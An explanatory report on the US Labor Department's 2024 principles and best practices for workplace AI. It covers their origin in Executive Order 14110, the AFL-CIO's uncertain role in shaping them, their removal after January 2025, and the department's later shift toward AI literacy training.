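# The AFL-CIO and the US Labor Department's 2024 Principles on AI and Worker Well-being

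## What did the Labor Department ask of AI developers and employers in 2024?

In 2024 the US Department of Labor published two documents on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The first (the Principles), dated May 16, set out eight principles for the companies that develop AI systems and the employers that use them. The second (the Best Practices guide), dated October 16, repeated the eight principles and added 31 recommended practices. Employers did not have to follow either document. President Biden had ordered the work in October 2023. The department took input from unions and many others, and Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, endorsed the guide.

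The AFL-CIO (American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations) is the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. Its member unions do most of the bargaining with employers. One member, the sheet metal and transportation workers' union SMART, put the number of affiliates at 65 in *2026 AFL-CIO convention delegates plan a unionized future*. The AFL-CIO's *2025 Year-End Report* (2025) gives a combined membership of nearly 15 million.

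The Labor Department is the main federal agency for working conditions. By its own count, it enforces more than 180 federal laws covering about 150 million workers and 10 million workplaces. Its Wage and Hour Division enforces the minimum wage and overtime pay, and its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces for hazards.

Those powers come from statutes, the laws that Congress passes. Where Congress has delegated the authority, an agency can also write regulations, which bind employers too. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains that an agency generally has to publish a proposed regulation, let the public comment, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The two AI documents of 2024 were guidance, which an agency can issue without these steps, quickly and with little public involvement,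 and can withdraw the same way. Guidance generally binds nobody. The Department of Labor's *Guidance Search* page warns that the department's guidance lacks the force of law unless a law provides otherwise or the text becomes part of a contract or grant.

### The mandate in Executive Order 14110

The Principles trace back to a few paragraphs of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 6(b) gave the Secretary of Labor 180 days to "develop and publish principles and best practices for employers" that could reduce AI's harms to employees' well-being and increase its benefits (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The secretary was to consult other agencies and outside bodies, "including labor unions and workers", but could decide whom to ask and how much weight to give their answers. Biden went further in the order's opening statement of policy, writing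 that all workers need a seat at the table, "including through collective bargaining", which is negotiation between an employer and a union that ends in an enforceable contract.

Biden also required the practices to include "specific steps for employers to take" and to cover, at a minimum, the risk of losing jobs to AI and the career opportunities it might create; labor standards and job quality, including pay, health, safety, equity and legally protected organizing; and employers' collection and use of data about their workers.

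The department covered all of that and also addressed developers, although Biden had asked only for advice to employers. It missed the order's 180-day deadline, which the law firm Mintz (2024) gives as April 27, 2024, in its review of the order. Two days after that date, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) listed the task as completed on schedule because agencies had "developed" principles and practices. Agencies may have had drafts by then, but the order required them to "develop and publish", and the department published the Principles 19 days after the deadline and the practices 172 days after it. The Principles, published in May, could not have met the order's terms alone because they contained no specific steps. The department promised those "soon" in its press release, *Biden-Harris administration announces groundbreaking AI principles for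 worker well-being* (2024).

The April statement went further than Biden's order on one point. The order had told the heads of agencies to consider encouraging the adoption of the guidelines through their own programs. By April, according to the White House, agencies were starting work to make the practices requirements for employers that receive federal funding, where the law allowed it. Guidance ordinarily gains force only as a condition in a contract or grant, and the plan would have used that method. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

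### The eight Principles

The May version of the Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* is a short web page that states each Principle in one sentence. The department labelled the first Principle its "North Star".

- **Worker empowerment.** Workers and their representatives, especially those from underserved communities, should know about AI systems at work and have "genuine input" in their design, development, testing, training, use and oversight.
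- **Ethical development.** Developers should design, build and train AI systems in a way that protects workers.
- **Governance and human oversight.** Organizations should have clear procedures for workplace AI, with people overseeing it and a process for evaluating it.
- **Transparency.** Employers should be open with workers and job seekers about the AI systems they use.
- **Labor and employment rights.** AI should not undermine the right to organize, rights to safety and to proper pay and hours, or protections against discrimination and retaliation.
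- **Enabling workers.** AI should assist and complement workers, and make their jobs better.
- **Support in transitions.** Employers should support or upskill workers when AI changes their jobs.
- **Worker data.** Employers and developers should limit the data about workers that AI systems collect or create, use it only for legitimate business aims, and protect it.

Worker input into design is a lot to ask, since many employers buy AI systems that another company has already designed. But under the first Principle, workers get only information and a hearing, and the employer still decides. The Principles apply to every sector and every stage from design to auditing, though not to the same extent everywhere, and the department asked each business to adapt them to its own situation with input from workers.

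The Principles barely changed between May and October. In May, the Department of Labor asked employers to "support or upskill" workers affected by AI. In the October edition of the Department's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, the chapter on that Principle uses "support and upskill", but the summary list at the front keeps "or".

### The practices added in October

Most of the new practices concern what the department called worker-impacting AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect workers. This includes systems that monitor people, affect their safety, change what their jobs involve, or influence a "significant employment decision". Such decisions cover hiring, job assignment, promotion, pay, scheduling, performance standards, discipline, dismissal and anything else about the terms of someone's work.

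The department asked developers to assess a product's likely impact before it reaches employers, commission independent audits, and publish the results in a form buyers can understand. The assessment should cover error rates, the risk of discrimination, and effects on workers' rights and job quality. Developers should build systems whose outputs a non-technical manager can follow and review afterwards, and they may forbid certain uses by contract. The department also said that people who label and check training data, in the United States or abroad, should have jobs that meet international labor standards and give them a way to report problems.

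The Labor Department asks employers to tell workers and their representatives before using AI that affects workers. The notice should explain what the system is for, how workers or applicants will interact with it, and whether it will monitor them, direct their work or inform decisions about them. Some unions have won stronger provisions in their contracts. The department says these may include informed consent before deployment, but it does not recommend such consent as a general practice.

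The guide says surprisingly little about bargaining. The North Star is the only one of the eight Principles with no itemized practices. It has a paragraph on involving workers early and regularly, which ends by advising employers with unionized workers to "bargain in good faith on the use of AI and electronic monitoring". For workers without a union, the opportunities for input are scattered through the other chapters. For example, a company's AI governance body should factor workers' views into its decisions, and an employer piloting a system should collect workers' reactions before extending it.

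The department's most precise advice is about decisions on individual workers. Employers should not rely solely on AI, or on data from electronic monitoring, to make a significant employment decision, and the people who decide should be trained to interpret the system's output. Suppose a manager passes over an employee for promotion after looking at a software score. If the score was "a principal basis" for the decision, the employer should explain in plain language what part the system played and which data it used. If the score was only a minor factor, the department does not call for an explanation, but the employee should still be able to appeal to a human and get a remedy, because the advice on appeals covers AI used "in whole or in part". Where feasible, workers should also be able to see and correct the data behind such decisions.

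The Labor Department asked employers to have AI systems that affect workers independently audited at regular intervals, and to report publicly on rights and safety, though they may withhold private and proprietary information. Employers that use electronic monitoring (technology that tracks workers' activity, location, performance or behavior) should choose the least invasive means that serves a legitimate, defined business purpose. They should tell workers when and why they are being monitored, and should not monitor them in locker rooms or break rooms.

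The Labor Department said that when AI threatens jobs, employers should train workers to work with the new systems before they are displaced, and should prioritize retraining displaced workers and moving them into other jobs in the organization "whenever feasible". It did not recommend severance or a notice period for layoffs.

Under the last practice, employers should not share workers' data outside the business and its agents without "freely given, informed, and specific consent", unless the law requires them to. A poorly drafted parenthesis mentions consultants, AI auditors and companies that merge with or buy the employer. It could be read as a list of agents, who can receive the data without workers' consent, or of outsiders, who cannot.

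### "Must", "should" and "can consider"

Of the 31 practices, 30 use the word "should". The exception is that employers whose productivity or profits rise because of AI "can consider" how workers might share in the gains, for example through higher wages, better benefits, payment for the use of their data, or shorter hours at the same pay. Julie Su, then the acting secretary, used firmer wording in her introduction to the same document, where she wrote that workers "should share in the benefits and rewards" of AI at their workplaces. Neither wording carries a penalty, so the difference matters only as a sign of what the department was prepared to call good practice. On that reading, the department expected a good employer to provide a plain-language explanation but treated a raise as only a suggestion.

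There are softer gradations too. Employers "should consider" pilots, and "may consider" appointing an executive to oversee data protection.

The department used "must" in six statements about what companies have to do. All six are under the Principle on labor and employment rights, and each repeats a duty that already existed. The table lists those duties beside the steps the department added in the same areas. The information on enforcing agencies comes from the Department of Labor's summary of its laws and from *Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

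| Area | Duty already in law, and main enforcer | Step added in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Organizing | Respect workers' rights under the National Labor Relations Act (National Labor Relations Board) | Tell workers about technology that can monitor organizing, or that could appear to |
| Pay and hours | Pay the minimum wage and overtime (Wage and Hour Division) | Keep AI-made schedules fair and predictable, with enough rest between shifts |
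| Safety | Meet safety standards and remove recognized serious hazards (OSHA) | Regularly evaluate AI systems that could significantly affect health and safety |
| Discrimination | Obey anti-discrimination law and accommodate disabilities (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission) | Audit AI before use for harsher effects on protected groups, and publish the results |
| Speaking up | Do not retaliate against workers who assert their rights (several agencies) | Encourage workers to raise concerns about AI |

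Two of these enforcers, the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, are separate from the Labor Department, so in those rows the department was describing laws that other agencies enforce.

The department's advice on bargaining partly overlaps with an existing legal duty. The National Labor Relations Act already requires employers to bargain in good faith with a union over wages, hours and other terms of employment, and an AI system that sets schedules or triggers discipline may well affect those terms. The department wrote only that employers "should" bargain, and it applied this advice to AI and monitoring in general, whether or not a particular system changes anyone's terms of work.

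Most of the other practices go well beyond what federal law requires. According to GAO, the Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting communications unless one party consents. It does not cover tracking devices or include anything like a "least invasive means" test, though some states are stricter. The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly covers explanation and correction. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that employers generally need a worker's consent to use background files or surveillance-based scores from an outside company. It also said employers must tell workers what data was behind an adverse decision and how to dispute errors. These requirements do not apply to scores that an employer produces in-house. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act provides for early warning of layoffs, but the call to retrain people and find them other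 jobs was advice.

### What the disclaimer gave away

The Department of Labor wrote on the second page of its Best Practices guide that the guide is non-binding and "does not require compliance with the principles described herein". It added that the guide does not change any existing statute, regulation or policy, or direct how anyone should interpret one. Agencies often use guidance to announce how they read a law, and courts sometimes give such readings some weight, but a worker in a lawsuit could hardly cite this guide for that purpose, given the disclaimer. The same section of Biden's order also led to a separate document reminding employers that use AI to pay for all hours worked, but that advice rested on an enforceable statute, the Fair Labor Standards Act.

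The department wrote that an employer can commit to the Principles "without implementing any of these best practices", which are "simply examples for employers to potentially follow". A company could therefore publicly endorse worker empowerment, transparency and human oversight, adopt no procedure for notice or appeal, and still be within the terms of the guide. This flexibility is defensible because a hospital chain and a ten-person machine shop need different procedures, but it means an outsider could check very little about a company's commitment to the Principles.

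In *DOL Issues Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Littler, a law firm that represents management, told clients in May that the Principles were non-binding but showed growing federal interest in AI in employment. On the day the Principles came out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Unveils Critical Steps to Protect Workers* (2024) announced that Microsoft and the job-search company Indeed would adopt them "as appropriate to their workplace". This was five months before the practices were published. In October the Department of Labor announced that it was aligning its own operations with the guide.

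## What part did the AFL-CIO play in shaping the guidance?

The AFL-CIO had good access to AI policymakers in 2023, mostly at the White House and in the Senate. Its effect on the Labor Department's text is much harder to establish. The department recommended much of what union leaders had asked for, but other groups wanted many of the same things, and no public document shows that the federation drafted or edited the guidance.

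### Meetings before the executive order

Much of this work fell to the Technology Institute, which the AFL-CIO launched in 2021 and calls the labor movement's think tank. In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy opened a public inquiry, through its *Request for Information* (2023), into the automated systems that employers use to "monitor, manage, and evaluate" workers. The White House then briefed unions on the inquiry in partnership with the institute. The only record of this briefing is a phrase in a list of the administration's outreach, which doesn't give a date or describe what anyone said. Because officials were explaining an inquiry to unions, the briefing is evidence of a working relationship but not that the unions made any particular request.

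The inquiry drew comments from 211 individuals and organizations, including 12 unions and 10 trade associations, according to GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024). Union commenters warned that surveillance could discourage organizing and damage morale, and that employers were not open about how they used it. The United Steelworkers (2023), an AFL-CIO affiliate that says it represents 850,000 workers, filed its own comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in *Comments Automated Worker Surveillance OSTP Final* (2023) that the government had allowed too little time.

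No filing under the AFL-CIO's name has been found. GAO cited an unnamed "union federation" that described employers making remote workers install software that let managers use the workers' cameras and microphones at home. This may well have been the AFL-CIO, but the country has other labor federations. The science office published the responses in 2024, but they were no longer on its website by July 2025, according to GAO.

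On June 30, 2023, the day after the comment period closed, White House officials held a listening session on AI with eleven labor representatives. Amanda Ballantyne, the Technology Institute's director, attended for the AFL-CIO. The other ten came from individual unions, including two outside the federation, the Teamsters and the National Education Association. The representatives asked employers and the administration to preserve good jobs and to let workers take part in decisions about how AI is deployed. They also complained about job cuts, less certain schedules, the collection of workers' data, tools that tracked the pace of work inaccurately, and threats to performers' ownership of their voices and likenesses. Some described useful systems, such as ones that eased the strain of repetitive or dangerous tasks.

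The White House summarized these points without saying who made each one, so there is no way to tell which were Ballantyne's. Its list of government participants includes nobody from the Labor Department, only officials from the science office, the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. If the unions' requests reached the department from this meeting, they did so indirectly.

Ballantyne had other contacts with the government. She sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal panel of outside advisers, according to *Executive Director, AFL-CIO Technology Institute*, her biography on the website of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The union's *Labor Innovation & Technology Summit* lists her and Julie Su, then deputy secretary of labor, among the guests at a technology conference. Su later introduced the Best Practices guide as acting secretary. The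 two probably knew of each other's work, but their attendance at the same conference doesn't show whether either influenced the other.

### Shuler's requests to the Senate

In the summer of 2023, the federation was focused mainly on Congress. According to *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (Kullgren, 2023), Shuler told journalists that August that the labor movement was still developing policy demands to take to Capitol Hill. The Technology Institute was studying union contracts for language that could protect jobs from AI, partly to inform its lobbying. As an example of her concerns, Shuler described an algorithm that made hotel housekeepers' shifts harder and less predictable by prioritizing expensive rooms.

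Shuler made her clearest recorded requests at the closed-door AI forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held in autumn 2023. In a later speech at Harvard, *AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery* (2023), she said she had told Schumer and a group of technology executives at one forum to bring workers in early, while companies were "still researching and developing the technology", to use workers' expertise, and to retrain those who would need other roles. The Washington Times (2023) reported that she attended a closed-door meeting in late October and then warned that AI would threaten rights, jobs and democracy if workers and unions had no part in "the entire innovation process".

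Ed Stackhouse worked as a Google rater, testing and evaluating the company's search and AI products. According to the Communications Workers of America's *CODE-CWA Member Brings Worker Voice to Senate AI Forum*, Shuler also told a Schumer forum about Stackhouse's view that raters' working conditions affected the quality of AI-generated search results.

Individual unions lobbied the Senate on their own behalf. The hotel workers' union UNITE HERE (2023) submitted a written statement on algorithmic management, robotics and surveillance in hospitality to a forum on November 1. Ameenah Salaam, the Communications Workers' secretary-treasurer, discussed AI's effects on workers in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. The unions were trying to influence legislation and were not addressing the Labor Department.

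### From the order to the listening sessions

Shuler welcomed Executive Order 14110 on the day Biden signed it. She called it "pioneering" in the statement that opens the Maritime Trades Department's *AFL-CIO Applauds Executive Order Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. CFO Dive reported that she also said AI needed frameworks that put "human values — not corporate profits" at the center. In an email to supporters that week, the AFL-CIO praised the order for supporting the right to organize, a say for workers in AI development, and training, but warned of "a long road ahead" before federal policy put workers first. The federation had made a similar point in July, when it responded to AI companies' voluntary commitments by asking for "robust guardrails".

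The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, liked some of the order's priorities but warned in a statement quoted by CFO Dive that its short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for "necessary stakeholder input".

By the time the Labor Department held its listening sessions six weeks later, it had already named its main concerns. The department's December 8 post, *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Workers* (2023), listed four dangers of AI that reappear in the guidance: job displacement, discrimination, the undermining of workers' rights and worsening job quality.

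The three sessions lasted 90 minutes each, according to the schedule in the construction trade magazine Walls & Ceilings. The December 13 session was open-ended. The department set aside December 14 for how developers and employers were designing and using AI, and December 15 for the views of workers, unions, worker advocates and AI researchers. It asked for comments on the three subjects Biden had told it to cover.

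In the Department of Labor's *Empowering workers with AI* (2024), two of the department's officials wrote that it had held listening sessions with unions and others to develop the eight Principles. These sessions are the most direct known link between unions and the guidance. But no transcript or list of speakers has surfaced, so it is not known whether anyone from the AFL-CIO spoke, or what any union asked for.

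No written submission from the AFL-CIO to the department about the guidance has been found either. The closest document from those weeks is a December 5 letter from The Leadership Conference (2023), a civil rights coalition whose letterhead lists Shuler among other leaders. The letter commented on the Office of Management and Budget's draft policy for the government's own use of AI, so it is weak evidence of what the AFL-CIO wanted from private employers.

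### The partnership with Microsoft

On December 11, two days before the first listening session, the AFL-CIO and Microsoft (2023) announced a partnership to teach labor leaders and workers about AI, bring workers' views into its development, and shape public policy on skills. Starting that winter, Microsoft would host summits where workers and union leaders could talk directly with its product developers. It would also run workshops for particular occupations through 2026.

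In the Senate, Shuler had asked technology companies for something close to this. Microsoft also agreed to a neutrality framework for future organizing by AFL-CIO unions. Under such an agreement, an employer commits to respect workers' choice about joining a union and to negotiate if they form one. The framework built on Microsoft's earlier agreement with the Communications Workers, which covered video game workers.

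Under their joint policy agenda, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO planned to support apprenticeships, career and technical education, and other help for workers who needed new skills. They announced no common position on monitoring, advance notice, appeals against automated decisions or bargaining over AI, which take up much of the Best Practices guide. If the partnership affected the guidance at all, it most likely affected the chapter on training.

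### How unions received the guidance

The Communications Workers of America praised the Principles on May 16, 2024, the day the Department of Labor published them. The union's president, Claude Cummings Jr., singled out human oversight, transparency and labor rights as necessary protections, and said workers without a union contract had little recourse if an AI system led to their unfair dismissal. The Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union said in an email that it had "contributed to the considerations" behind the Principles, according to CIO Dive, but did not specify which considerations or how it had contributed.

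There is no known AFL-CIO statement on the May Principles. The federation did comment on the Senate's bipartisan AI framework, which appeared at about the same time. *AFL-CIO Emphasizes Role of Unions in AI Future Amid New Senate Framework*, from the school administrators' union AFSA, reports that the federation stressed the role of unions in turning the framework into law. The federation may have cared more about legislation than about advice to employers, though the lack of a known statement is weak evidence for that.

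At the online launch of the Best Practices guide in October, Shuler called it "an important new tool" for showing employers the value of engaging their workers, according to the Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary Su unveils Artificial Intelligence Best Practices to improve job quality* (2024). FEDmanager's *DOL Unveils AI Principles Designed to Protect Workers' Rights* quotes her as saying that "we are in the wild west right now", with technologies that had "zero guardrails". She endorsed the guide but did not claim that the AFL-CIO had helped to write it.

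Amy Pannoni, a Microsoft vice president, said at the same event that incorporating workers' perspectives was part of the Principles, part of the company's approach and "a key component of our partnership with AFL-CIO". She was drawing a comparison and did not say that the partnership had produced any of the department's recommendations.

Another speaker, Rebecca Finlay, did claim some credit. She runs the Partnership on AI, whose members include Google and Microsoft, and said the department's recommendations "build on our Shared Prosperity Guidelines".

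### How much of the text can the federation claim?

Several of the unions' recorded concerns have a counterpart in the guidance, usually in a weaker form.

| What union leaders raised | Who raised it, and where | What the department recommended | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving workers from the research stage | Shuler, at a Senate forum | "Genuine input" into design, development and testing | A share in the final decision |
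| Taking part in decisions on deployment | Unions, at the White House | Good-faith bargaining where there is a union, and worker input into AI governance | A vote or veto for workers without a union |
| Retraining | Shuler, at a Senate forum | Training before displacement, then retraining and reassignment | A guaranteed job, since reassignment applies "whenever feasible" |
| Unpredictable schedules | Unions, at the White House | Fair and predictable scheduling | A fixed period of notice |
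| Sharing the wealth that AI creates | Shuler, in the speech Kullgren reported | Employers "can consider" it | A recommendation to do it |

The guidance gave performers very little. Their ownership of their voices and likenesses came up at the White House in June 2023, during the Hollywood writers' strike, but the Department of Labor included no practice about it. The guidance mentions intellectual property only once, when it says that people who review training data should have a way to report unauthorized use of such property.

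The call in that same passage for decent jobs for these workers is the most suggestive match with Shuler's known statements. Biden had not required the guidance to cover the subject, and Shuler had described a Google rater's experience to the Senate the previous autumn. But by 2023 researchers and journalists were also writing about poor conditions in this kind of work, so the department could have got the idea elsewhere.

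The rest of the overlap is weaker evidence because the order explains much of it. Biden had already told the department which subjects to cover and endorsed giving workers a say. Any influence the AFL-CIO had on those choices would have come before October 30, 2023, and no public record connects the June session to the wording of the order.

The identifiable sources of the guide's text come from outside the AFL-CIO. The Department of Labor based the guide's data chapter on the Fair Information Practice Principles, a long-standing set of privacy standards. The guide's call for human review that is "accessible, equitable, effective, maintained" closely follows the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. The guide links to work by the Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, but to nothing by the AFL-CIO.

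The department also credited workers, researchers, academics, employers and developers, and had held a separate listening session for companies. Some passages suit employers well, such as the exemption for proprietary information in public audits and the freedom to adopt the Principles without any of the practices. It would be equally rash to credit these passages to business lobbying or the North Star principle to Shuler, because the only evidence in either case is that a group got something it would have liked.

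There is good evidence that the administration consulted the AFL-CIO on AI and work, and that the department consulted unions on the guidance. The department also clearly adopted ideas the federation had publicly supported. That it did so because the federation asked is an inference, though a fairly plausible one for the emphasis on involving workers early, which Shuler repeatedly pressed for and which became the department's first Principle. There is no evidence that the AFL-CIO wrote any of the text.

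The Department of Labor said it had partnered with its own staff unions, which represent about two-thirds of its 15,000 employees, to set up the board that oversees its internal use of AI. Their role is better documented than the AFL-CIO's role in shaping the guidance. The AFL-CIO may have had comparable influence through phone calls and private meetings, which seldom leave a public record. The department's drafts, its correspondence with the federation or a list of speakers from December 15 could settle much of the question.

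## What happened to the guidance after January 2025?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda he cancelled in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He wrote that the previous administration had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" throughout the government, and his first example was diversity, equity and inclusion. He gave no reason specific to AI.

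The revocation did not by itself cancel the Principles or the Best Practices guide, which the Labor Department had already published. Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the 78 documents and rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

Trump also revoked two other Biden orders the same day, one on racial equity and one that set up the White House Gender Policy Council. The department had cited both to define "underserved communities", and the guide's first Principle singles out workers from those communities.

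### Executive Order 14179

Trump signed a second order, devoted to AI, on January 23. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) required his advisers on science, AI and national security to review all actions taken under Biden's AI order and identify any that conflicted, or might conflict, with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

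A document was at risk only if the reviewers identified it and the agency then acted. Some legal summaries didn't make this clear. Mintz's *Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, for example, told clients that Trump had called for the immediate suspension and eventual revocation of anything agencies had issued under Biden's order. Trump wanted the review to start immediately but set no deadline for finishing it. He did set deadlines for a new AI action plan (180 days) and for revising two memoranda on the government's own use of AI (60 days).

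He did not mention the Labor Department's guidance. In *New Executive Order Issued on AI; Prior AI Order Revoked*, Kelley, Wang and O'Brien, three lawyers at Littler, expected the Principles to be among the documents under review.

The White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). It said Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", and that the burdens on companies would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It also said AI development had to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Best Practices guide was voluntary, so the complaint about burdens hardly fits it. The complaint about social agendas may fit better, given how much the department wrote about equity, but the White House did not make that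 connection.

### Did the department withdraw the guide?

Reports over the next month differed on what had happened to the guide. On January 28, Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, published by the legal news service Law360, that the department had withdrawn the guide the week before and taken down the web page where it gathered its AI resources. On January 31, the law firm K&L Gates wrote in *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025) that the department had marked the guide as possibly outdated, and that the guide was missing from some places where people could previously find it.

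On February 12, the law firm Mintz found the guide still available, "at least for now", and thought Trump's order had not affected it. On February 21, *Gone but Not Forgotten*, an alert from the law firm Cooley, listed it among the documents the department had removed from its website.

Most of these accounts can be reconciled. The department may have taken down its AI landing page and some links in January but left the file available by direct link, then deleted it between February 12 and 21. It seems to have been removing AI documents around then, because K&L Gates found the department's AI guidance for federal contractors online on January 31 and Mintz could not find it on February 12. But Cooley did not say when it had checked, so the February 21 date is uncertain.

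*Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (Capezza, Piercey and colleagues, 2025), a law journal's reprint of the Mintz article, repeats the February sentence word for word, so it is not evidence that anyone checked again that summer whether the guide was still online.

The warning that K&L Gates saw was probably a general notice about old press releases, not a ruling on the guide. The Department of Labor put it at the top of both its October 2024 press release about the guide and its account of the launch event, to say that from January 20, 2025, some releases might be outdated or no longer match current policy. That date is Inauguration Day, three days before Trump signed Executive Order 14179, so the notice is very unlikely to reflect the result of the review that order required.

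It is unclear whether the department formally rescinded the guide. Taking down a page makes a document harder to find, whereas rescinding guidance means declaring that it no longer represents the agency's position. The National Labor Relations Board's 2022 memorandum on electronic monitoring was rescinded in 2025, according to a footnote in *Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman* (Goldman, 2026). None of the four accounts of the Labor Department's guide cites a rescission notice, and the department's press release does not contain one, though the department may have issued one elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the department still hosts the file in late 2026, although copies survive.

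The department could drop the guide as easily as it had issued it, so the lack of a formal notice matters much less than it would for a regulation. A notice would have made the department's position clearer but would not have changed anyone's legal obligations.

### What workers and employers lost

In practice, unions could no longer tell employers that the Labor Department currently recommended advance notice of AI systems or a human appeal against automated decisions. This did not remove any legal duties from employers, because the guide had created none.

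The revocation of Biden's order may have mattered more than the missing web page. The April 2024 plan to make the practices a condition of federal funding was the guide's best chance of becoming binding, and the plan depended on an administration that supported it.

Existing laws still applied to employers' use of AI. Cooley reminded employers that the main federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability cover decisions made with AI, and that the Fair Labor Standards Act applies when they use AI to track their workers. The firm said the department had also removed an April 2024 bulletin on how employers' use of AI could violate laws on pay, family leave, breaks for nursing mothers and lie detector tests, but those laws stayed in force.

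Management lawyers therefore tended to play down the change. Joseph Lockinger of Cooley told Cullen that the agencies' guidance had largely said that existing employment laws apply to AI tools, which was still true. David Walton of Fisher Phillips said employers should develop guardrails on their own. Adam Forman of Epstein Becker Green advised them to keep consulting the withdrawn documents, both to comply with current law and to prepare for the state laws he expected.

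Lockinger's description fits the documents that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed on January 27, which explained how discrimination law applies to hiring software. It fits the Best Practices guide less well, because most of the steps the department recommended went beyond federal law. Although that law remained in force, it covered little of what the department had added.

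Olga Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union said that removing the EEOC's documents would increase uncertainty for employers and worsen existing harms to workers. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to represent employers, told Cullen that companies rely on informal federal guidance when they write policies on questions the courts have not yet addressed. He thought businesses might be as "nervous" about the reversal as civil rights advocates were.

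Scherer's point is a good reason to think non-binding advice has some effect, but it is hard to say how much this guide had. The department published it only three months before Trump took office. Few companies could have written policies around it in that time, and no known study has measured whether any did.

Employer-side critics also objected to the Biden administration's whole approach. Kelley and colleagues noted criticism that it had promoted a pro-union agenda across the government, and they expected the new administration to develop AI guidance through public notice and comment, with a broader range of views. In testimony to a House committee in early 2026, Kelley argued that premature AI-specific rules could stifle innovation and leave companies with a patchwork of state and local requirements. He wanted policymakers to clarify how existing statutes apply to AI and to enforce them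 effectively.

That position depends on agencies enforcing the statutes, and worker advocates' strongest complaint was about enforcement. Goldman, a former Labor Department and EEOC official who had worked on Biden's AI policies, told the House in February 2026 that the administration had "actively removed guidance and stopped crucial enforcement". She said the EEOC had dismissed every complaint based on disparate impact, the legal theory that covers policies which look neutral but fall harder on one group. Hiring software can discriminate in this way without anyone intending it to. Workers can still sue on their own, as Lockinger pointed out, but they first need to know that software played a part in the decision, which the guide had recommended telling them.

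### AI literacy and training

The Labor Department remained active on AI after 2025 but concentrated on training. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan set the direction. Time reported that the plan recommended identifying, revising or repealing regulations that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". The plan also prioritized teaching workers AI skills, according to Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*.

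On February 13, 2026, the department published an AI Literacy Framework, which expanded on an earlier guidance letter about AI training. The Department of Labor (2026) addressed it to state workforce agencies, job centers, community colleges and organizations that receive its training grants. Like the 2024 guide, it creates no legal requirements. It defines AI literacy as the basic skills people need to "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", with a focus on generative AI, which produces text and images.

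The framework covers five skills: understanding how AI works, exploring its uses, giving it clear instructions, checking its output and using it responsibly. It also has seven principles for teaching them, including that training should be hands-on and tied to people's jobs, and that employers should deal with obstacles such as poor internet access. Fisher Phillips, which represents management, noted that the framework contains nothing about worker protections or safeguards against discrimination.

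The two documents share some concerns but differ mostly in who has to be careful. In 2024 the department had also asked employers to train as many of their staff as possible, from executives to frontline workers.

| Subject | Best Practices guide, 2024 | AI Literacy Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Employers teach staff about the AI in use, including how to raise concerns | Employers and training providers teach staff to use AI well |
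| Checking AI output | Managers review it before making significant employment decisions | Workers verify facts and look for errors in their own tasks |
| Data | Employers limit and protect the data they hold about workers | Workers protect sensitive information when they use AI |
| Accountability | Employers explain decisions and offer an appeal | Workers answer for work they do with AI |

The skills in the right-hand column are useful, and understanding AI errors may help workers challenge them. But learning to write better prompts does little for a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software.

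### The department under Keith Sonderling

Keith Sonderling has led the department for most of 2026. He ran its Wage and Hour Division for part of Trump's first term and served as an EEOC commissioner from 2020 to 2024, according to PLANADVISER's *Labor Secretary Nominee Sonderling Faces Senate Questions on Ethics, AI*. He returned as deputy secretary in March 2025 and became acting secretary in April 2026, when Lori Chavez-DeRemer left amid allegations that she had abused her position. The Senate confirmed him as secretary on September 30, 47 to 41, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary*.

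At his confirmation hearing in July, Sonderling said consultants and the technology industry were driving a "gloom and doom narrative" about AI and jobs, according to AP's *Trump's labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation* (2026). He expected AI to make people more productive and workplaces safer, but added that "we can't get that information yet". The department was collecting information from companies and unions on the use of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would review it, and the department would use the results to direct training money to the states.

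Unions therefore still have a channel to the department on AI, but Sonderling described its purpose as better-targeted training. He did not describe it as a way to give workers a say in how employers choose or use AI, which was the first of the 2024 Principles.

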